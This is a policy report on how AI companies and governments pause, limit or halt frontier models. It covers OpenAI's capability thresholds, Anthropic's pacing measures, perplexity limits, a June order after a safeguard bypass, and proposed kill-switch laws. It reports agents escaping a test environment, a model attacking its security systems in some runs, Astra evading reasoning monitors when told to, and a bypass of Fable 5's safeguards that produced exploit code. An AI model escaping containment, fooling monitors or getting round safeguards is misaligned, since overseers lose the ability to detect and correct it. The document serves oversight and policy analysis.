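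The company deserves credit for imposing the stricter rules 25 days before it confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. If it had waited for confirmation, it would have spent most of August developing a Critical model under the old security rules.

The threshold was less useful for predicting where harm would come from. The model that broke into Hugging Face was not Astra, and the break-in happened before OpenAI had rated any model Critical. The immediate problem was that the test environment failed to contain the agents. A company that measures only what its models can do will miss this kind of failure, just as a city that counts only injuries would miss taxis blocking ambulances. OpenAI later addressed it by isolating the systems in which models train and monitoring far more of their activity.

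### Restart and release

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Under its policy, the decision belonged to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designated. Neither the August statements nor OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced the restart, identified who made the decision. OpenAI had arranged for government agencies and AI safety organisations to test Astra, but its policy did not require their approval or any public discussion.

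The published evidence for release was mixed. In one set of cybersecurity tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disguised harmful requests, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test, based on the July break-in, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. With its usual safeguards removed, Sol tried this in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none.

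But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra was harder to monitor. One of the main safeguards is a system that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in that reasoning, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when researchers told it to. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that not observing failures does not establish reliability across settings. The case for release therefore rested more on how well Astra behaved in tests than on certainty that staff would notice if it misbehaved.

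The standard version of Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, and at first only a small group of testers could use the model for them, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI planned to extend this access to people who defend computer systems. A capability threshold can thus lead a company to release a model with limits on its dangerous abilities, rather than release it in full or halt the release.

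OpenAI also introduced a smaller rule that is closer to a true freeze trigger than its Critical threshold is. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing is therefore the default when they are uncertain, although people still have to carry it out. The monitoring requires substantial computing power, roughly 20 per cent of the amount used by the monitored activity.

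### Anthropic's steps in November 2026

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point at which the company's AI lets it make two years of progress in one. By then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its internal AI development, but neither step would pause that development.

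In an August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. It then gave METR 11 weeks of access to internal data. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the company's own AI. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold had already been crossed.

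If progress doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier rate, slightly below the threshold. Anthropic was at the threshold only if the overall pace counts. The uncertainty in METR's estimate is much larger than this difference, so the data could not have clearly triggered an automatic rule under either reading. On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met in a filing for its share sale, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Basing the trigger on a forecast suits a danger that could grow quickly.

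Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced further steps on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so that it could improve security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend). It stopped the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

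Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and no measured indicator set its length. It is a self-imposed moratorium. The hold on releases has a restart condition, but no published number for how good the filters must be. The 14-day wait is the most automatic of the three because it applies to every new frontier model without a new decision and, like a circuit breaker, ends after a fixed time.

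The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the six-week training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*. Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay's length. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and the delay does not bind other companies. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the time to fix its security, a benefit the estimate does not measure.

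Outsiders have little way to check any of this, because measuring a delay requires knowing when training would otherwise have started, and only Anthropic knows its original plan. Even METR's findings are hard to assess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most convincing, and Rodriguez notes that the public must rely heavily on METR's judgement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

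### Perplexity as a shared limit

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an indicator that several companies could share. An AI language model begins as a system trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Perplexity measures how badly it does this on text kept out of its training. The figures OpenAI publishes are log-perplexities:

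log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

where N is the number of tokens in the test text and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity itself is e raised to this value. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0. If the value is 0.69, the model typically gives the right token a probability of one half.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives values measured on the company's own code. The right-hand column shows them converted to typical probabilities (geometric means), assuming natural logarithms.

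| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The essay does not name the limit, but the range in the last row is an obvious candidate. Work would restart after a concrete milestone, such as the development of a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. This milestone is sensible because Astra can evade those monitors. The proposal does not specify who would decide whether a new monitor was good enough. Altman endorsed common limits, according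 to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*.

A perplexity limit has practical advantages over a test of dangerous abilities. Developers can measure perplexity throughout training and see the limit approaching, whereas OpenAI could assess Astra's abilities only once Astra had them. Developers also do not have to guess which ability will be dangerous. Pachocki says it was not clear beforehand that mathematical breakthroughs would appear at 0.76.

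The same fact is a weakness, because nobody can say what a model at 0.70 will be able to do. Pachocki lists this disconnect from real tasks among four problems with the measure. Another is that companies use different test texts and training data. They also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte file equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If the first divides the file into 250 tokens and the second into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0, and a limit of 0.9 would stop only the first. Dividing the loss by bytes instead of tokens removes this distortion.

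Microsoft has shown that models from different companies can be compared. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, using OpenAI's test text with permission and dividing it the same way. But a permanent rule could hardly rely on one competitor's private code, and a shared test text would have to stay secret or companies could train on it.

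Pachocki also concedes that perplexity misses progress made after the initial training, including the step-by-step reasoning that greatly improved recent models. This may be the most serious problem, because a company that reached the limit could keep improving its models by other means. Mowshowitz points out that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the newer model was far more capable. The large run that OpenAI held back in August was reinforcement learning, which takes place after the initial training, so a limit on perplexity alone would probably not have covered it. The proposal would therefore need the "other measurements" that Pachocki allows for alongside perplexity.

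The last problem is that log-perplexity has an unknown floor above zero, because some of any text is unpredictable. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of the error a better model could remove if the floor is 0.6, but only a fifth if it is 0.3. Equal steps in the indicator may therefore represent very different steps in ability, and will tend to understate progress as models approach the floor.

METR calculated from OpenAI's data, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that loss (log-perplexity) had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to AI doing the work. The philosopher Toby Ord has questioned whether the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI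 admits that its test sample is small. If METR's reading is right, models may pass a limit before companies finish a year of negotiating it.

### Who should set the thresholds

OpenAI's policy allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but if several companies have similar clauses, one careless developer could still lower the standard for all of them.

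OpenAI's instruction to halt at the Critical level is clearer than the policy that the 2025 audit *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticised as vague. Most of the remaining vagueness is in the condition for restarting, which is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk that OpenAI assesses itself.

Pachocki's proposal would involve several companies instead of one, but all of them would be AI developers. The experts in the Oxford *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* generally wanted other stakeholders involved too. Amodei has also called for legislation, and the US government showed in June that it could force a company to withdraw a model without any agreed threshold. With a published limit that outsiders helped to choose, companies would at least know in advance what would stop them, and a company would find it harder to rewrite the limit when one of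 its own models came close.

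## Government powers to halt AI systems

A company can change its own capability threshold but must obey a government order. The order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone in June 2026 was not based on a published threshold, and members of Congress had to ask what would end it. Politicians, officials and companies have since proposed rules that would settle some of these questions in advance.

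### The June 2026 order

The two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, are the same underlying system with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests likely to help an attacker. Anthropic released both on 9 June. On 12 June, it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use them. The requirement applied "until further notice" and carried civil and criminal penalties, but the letter did not explain why it was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

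The order was based on a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws and that every model tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If these tests are right, the order was a false alarm, because it took away an ability that attackers could easily get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government disclosed no national-security finding to counter it.

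Anthropic objected on the day of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass and knew of no harm from it. It argued that no developer can make safeguards that nobody can bypass, so applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

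The legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick had used an export-control procedure in which the department privately tells an individual company that it needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation he cited concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the order covered every foreign national. Using the model may also not count as an export, because a user who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model. The department could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

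Lutnick's department acted without a review by other agencies. According to S&P Global (2026), its export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no such review was required. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) what evidence the department had, what criteria it would use to restore access and who would decide.

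Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also refuses harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June Lutnick determined that appropriate safeguards were in place and let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

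It is unclear how much the classifier mattered to the restart. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about bypasses and joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the restart to these commitments. The restart condition matched the reason for the halt if the classifier was decisive, but if the commitments were, the government used the halt as leverage to obtain something else.

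Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a scale that could supply the missing threshold. It would score a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could find it. Anthropic says the June bypass would have scored low on the first two criteria. Because the companies are writing the scale for their own products, a government that relied on it would need an independent body to score bypasses.

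That month, under pressure from the administration but without an order, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models only to users the government had vetted, while objecting that this should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for new models but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Developers therefore cannot prepare for any thresholds the framework sets.

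### What stops harmful AI systems

AI systems that cause harm are rarely halted. Perez studied 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately read the reports on each case and classified what had stopped the system and what could have stopped it. Perez wrote the questions in advance, settled disagreements by fixed rules and decided the hard cases personally. Perez excluded 187 cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

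| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A company or other private body withdrew it | 76 |
| A government agency or executive ordered a halt | 58 |
| A court ordered a halt | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A built-in technical cutoff worked | 32 |

In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, somebody could have halted the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible only in principle. Perez classified 506 of these as legal gaps, in which the technology to stop the system existed but nobody had the authority to require its use, and the other 126 as technical gaps.

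For the systems that worry lawmakers most, the gap was more often technical than legal. It was technical in 30 of 35 cases involving agents, which act over many steps with little supervision, and in 80 per cent of cases involving physical harm. A new legal power to halt AI would have helped with many past harms, such as those from biased scoring systems, but it would do less about a runaway agent unless the law also required companies to build a working way to stop it.

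The classifications are less certain than the totals suggest. Claude and Codex agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 per cent of cases, but Perez's statistics imply chance agreement of about 63 per cent, because most cases fell into the "nothing" category. They agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60 per cent of cases. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed, and reclassified five.

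Perez coded deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, although no technology can reliably screen them out beforehand. Of the 506 legal gaps, 236 involved harm from false or damaging information. If Perez had coded all 236 as technical gaps instead, the legal share would have fallen from 80 to 43 per cent. That is an extreme assumption, but it shows that the finding about missing authority is much weaker than the finding that most systems kept running.

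Even the 80 per cent figure is uncertain, because the database collects things that went wrong and so probably misses many systems that somebody stopped in time. The definition of a stop is also hard to apply. Uber's suspension of driverless testing after a fatal crash counts as a stop, but a shopping centre's withdrawal of its security robots within days of one hitting a child does not.

### Laws already in force

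Among the forty instruments in the survey, Perez found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of the seven cover a system while it is running:

- **The EU's AI Act** requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, and their users must suspend them if they have reason to see a risk. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No public authority can order anyone to press the stop button.
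- **Korea's informatization law** lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.
- **Vietnam's AI law** requires companies to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and lets state agencies require a suspension, recall or reassessment.

The other four mostly concern services or breaches of rules. China's two sets of measures allow a service to be suspended, and a second Korean law lets a minister order a company to end a violation. California's law requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content.

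Most of these laws leave the regulated company to judge whether the danger is great enough to require a halt, and none fully specifies when a halted system may resume. The clearest restart rule in Perez's account is in the PAUSE Act, a California bill that failed. If a user of a companion chatbot credibly expressed a crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator reviewed the case. The bill had an indicator, a threshold, an automatic halt and a restart rule, but the moderator would have worked for the company.

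### The proposals

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) would give the secretary of homeland security the power to order a shutdown. It covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing power and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to stop a model, cut off users and suspend particular accounts. The secretary could order any of these steps, or milder ones, after one of four events:

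- the model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it behaves in a way its developer did not intend and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage;
- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The second event has a measured threshold, but it can occur only after people have died or lost a great deal of money. The fourth could cause false alarms because it includes a model that changes its operating rules without permission, with no minimum level of harm. A programming agent that altered one minor restriction might qualify. Under the bill, the secretary "may" act but is never required to, which leaves cases between these extremes to the secretary's discretion.

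All four events exclude structured testing, so they might not cover the July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but the published text is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. A lawyer could argue that agents have left the test once they reach the open internet, but a clearer definition would avoid that dispute.

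California's proposal came from the state's Government Operations Agency and four outside experts. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required a shutdown capability, but he asked for recommendations on the same subject in September 2026, after the hacking incidents alarmed the public (Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). He released them on 18 November. The table compares the two proposals with the emergency power that Perez recommends. The California details are from UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

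| | AI Kill Switch Act | California | Perez |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One of four events has occurred | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | Serious, imminent harm |
| Who orders the halt | Secretary of homeland security | State officials | The agency that oversees the system |
| Duration | No limit | Until the imminent danger has passed | A short fixed period, renewable on new evidence |
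| Appeal | To the secretary, then a federal court | To a court, which can suspend the order | Prompt review |
| Restart | No condition stated | Officials withdraw the order when the danger has passed | Conditions written into each order, with a named person or body to certify them |

Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to reply. The model would stay off in the meantime, and no reply would count as a refusal. The company could then go to court, but the bill gives judges no test for when the halt should end.

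California's shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state would also license independent auditors and might assign them to companies, which would reduce auditors' incentive to please the companies they audit.

A separate recommendation would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state could base a cap on that amount, though the published summaries give no number.

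Neither proposal is law. The Kill Switch Act went to a House subcommittee in July, and its sponsor Ted Lieu said in August that it had to pass this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). California's recommendations need legislation, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Newsom is about to leave office, so the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, would probably decide whether to sign one.

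In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares powerful models to aircraft. He proposes that an independent body test any model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable. Crossing the computing threshold would trigger a test, but a halt would depend on a judgement about the results.

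A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, published by Politico in October, would put tighter limits on government power. The Next Web reported that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Kill Switch Act lets officials act first and defend the order later. Having to go to court first would have forced Lutnick to present the Amazon report to a judge, but it could delay officials by hours if an agent were already attacking a hospital. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, and Anthropic has promised to rewrite that wording.

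### An international halt

A national order to halt an AI system applies only within the country's borders, or to the companies its government can reach. In July 2026, 1,293 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". None of the three international instruments in Perez's survey contains a binding stop requirement.

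Governments could halt AI systems through the specialised chips on which developers train and run large models. Perez describes proposals for chips that would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed a licence key. As with a sunset clause, whoever wanted to continue would have to make the case. Governments could in principle agree to withhold renewal above a certain capability level, without waiting for each company to obey an order.

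The scheme would not cover chips already sold without the mechanism, or chips made by countries that produce their own. It would also give enormous power to whoever issues the keys. Current export controls determine who may buy chips, and no instrument in Perez's survey covers stopping chips that are already running.

In September Amodei proposed coordinated checkpoints, at which companies would agree not to pass a set capability level until certain conditions were met. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day. It remains voluntary, as does the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It recommends internal controls, outside audits and a board committee, but does not mention halting a system.

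### Objections and replies

TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warns that a false alarm could take a model away from businesses that depend on it. The June order affected hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's count. Both main proposals allow milder measures, such as disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version. Anthropic's eventual fix similarly redirects blocked requests to an older model and leaves the rest of Fable 5 running. But the fix took two weeks to build, so companies would need to have such partial stops ready beforehand.

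Others fear political misuse. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the June order was part of the administration's feud with Anthropic over the military use of its models. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, argues that a government able to hold up a product can extract concessions from its maker. No public evidence establishes Lutnick's motive, and the bypass was real. But he gave no reason for the order, and lifted it after the company made commitments that went beyond fixing the bypass. Amodei proposes limiting the power to four named dangers and adding protections against favouritism. Published criteria and quick access to a court would also make it harder for an official to single out one company for something its competitors' models can also do.

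Free-market critics, including AEI in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argue that licensing protects large firms from new competitors. The Kill Switch Act answers most of this objection by exempting academic and non-commercial users and companies below its revenue threshold. But a small company with a dangerous model would also be exempt unless the secretary revised the definitions, which the bill requires every year.

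Its penalties are also better suited to small companies than to large ones. Defying a shutdown order could cost $20 million a day, which is far more than the daily revenue of a company that takes in $500 million a year, but less than that of a company that takes in over $7.3 billion. A shutdown still depends on the company's cooperation, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out, and stopping the model does not undo what an agent has already done. Instructions the agent has sent to other systems may still run.

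RANE raises the objection that US limits could let Chinese rivals win. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, replies that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning that customers will trust systems that somebody can stop (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026)). That may be true of customers, but it does not address foreign developers who continue their work. The objection is strong against halting a capability that rivals already have, as Kimi K2.7 apparently did in June. It is weak against shutting down a particular system that is causing damage, because the shutdown ends that damage regardless of what anyone does in China.

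### Whether the public has a say

None of these laws and proposals gives the public a part in deciding when a halted system may resume. Under the EU's act, anyone can complain to a regulator, which must take the complaint into account. In the June case, the members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the export law's public notice process, but that process takes place before a control begins and does not affect when it ends. The Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress after each order but exempts the companies' confidential submissions from freedom of information laws. California's emergency office would investigate after every shutdown and update its guidance, but it would not have to hold a hearing.

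An emergency order may have to take effect within minutes, which is a good reason to leave the public out of the first decision but a weaker reason to exclude it once the system is off. Because Perez's orders would expire, officials could be allowed to impose the first halt alone, for 14 days, but required to justify any renewal at a public hearing, withholding only details that would help an attacker. In June 2026, that hearing would have fallen on the 26th, the day Lutnick partly lifted the order by letter.
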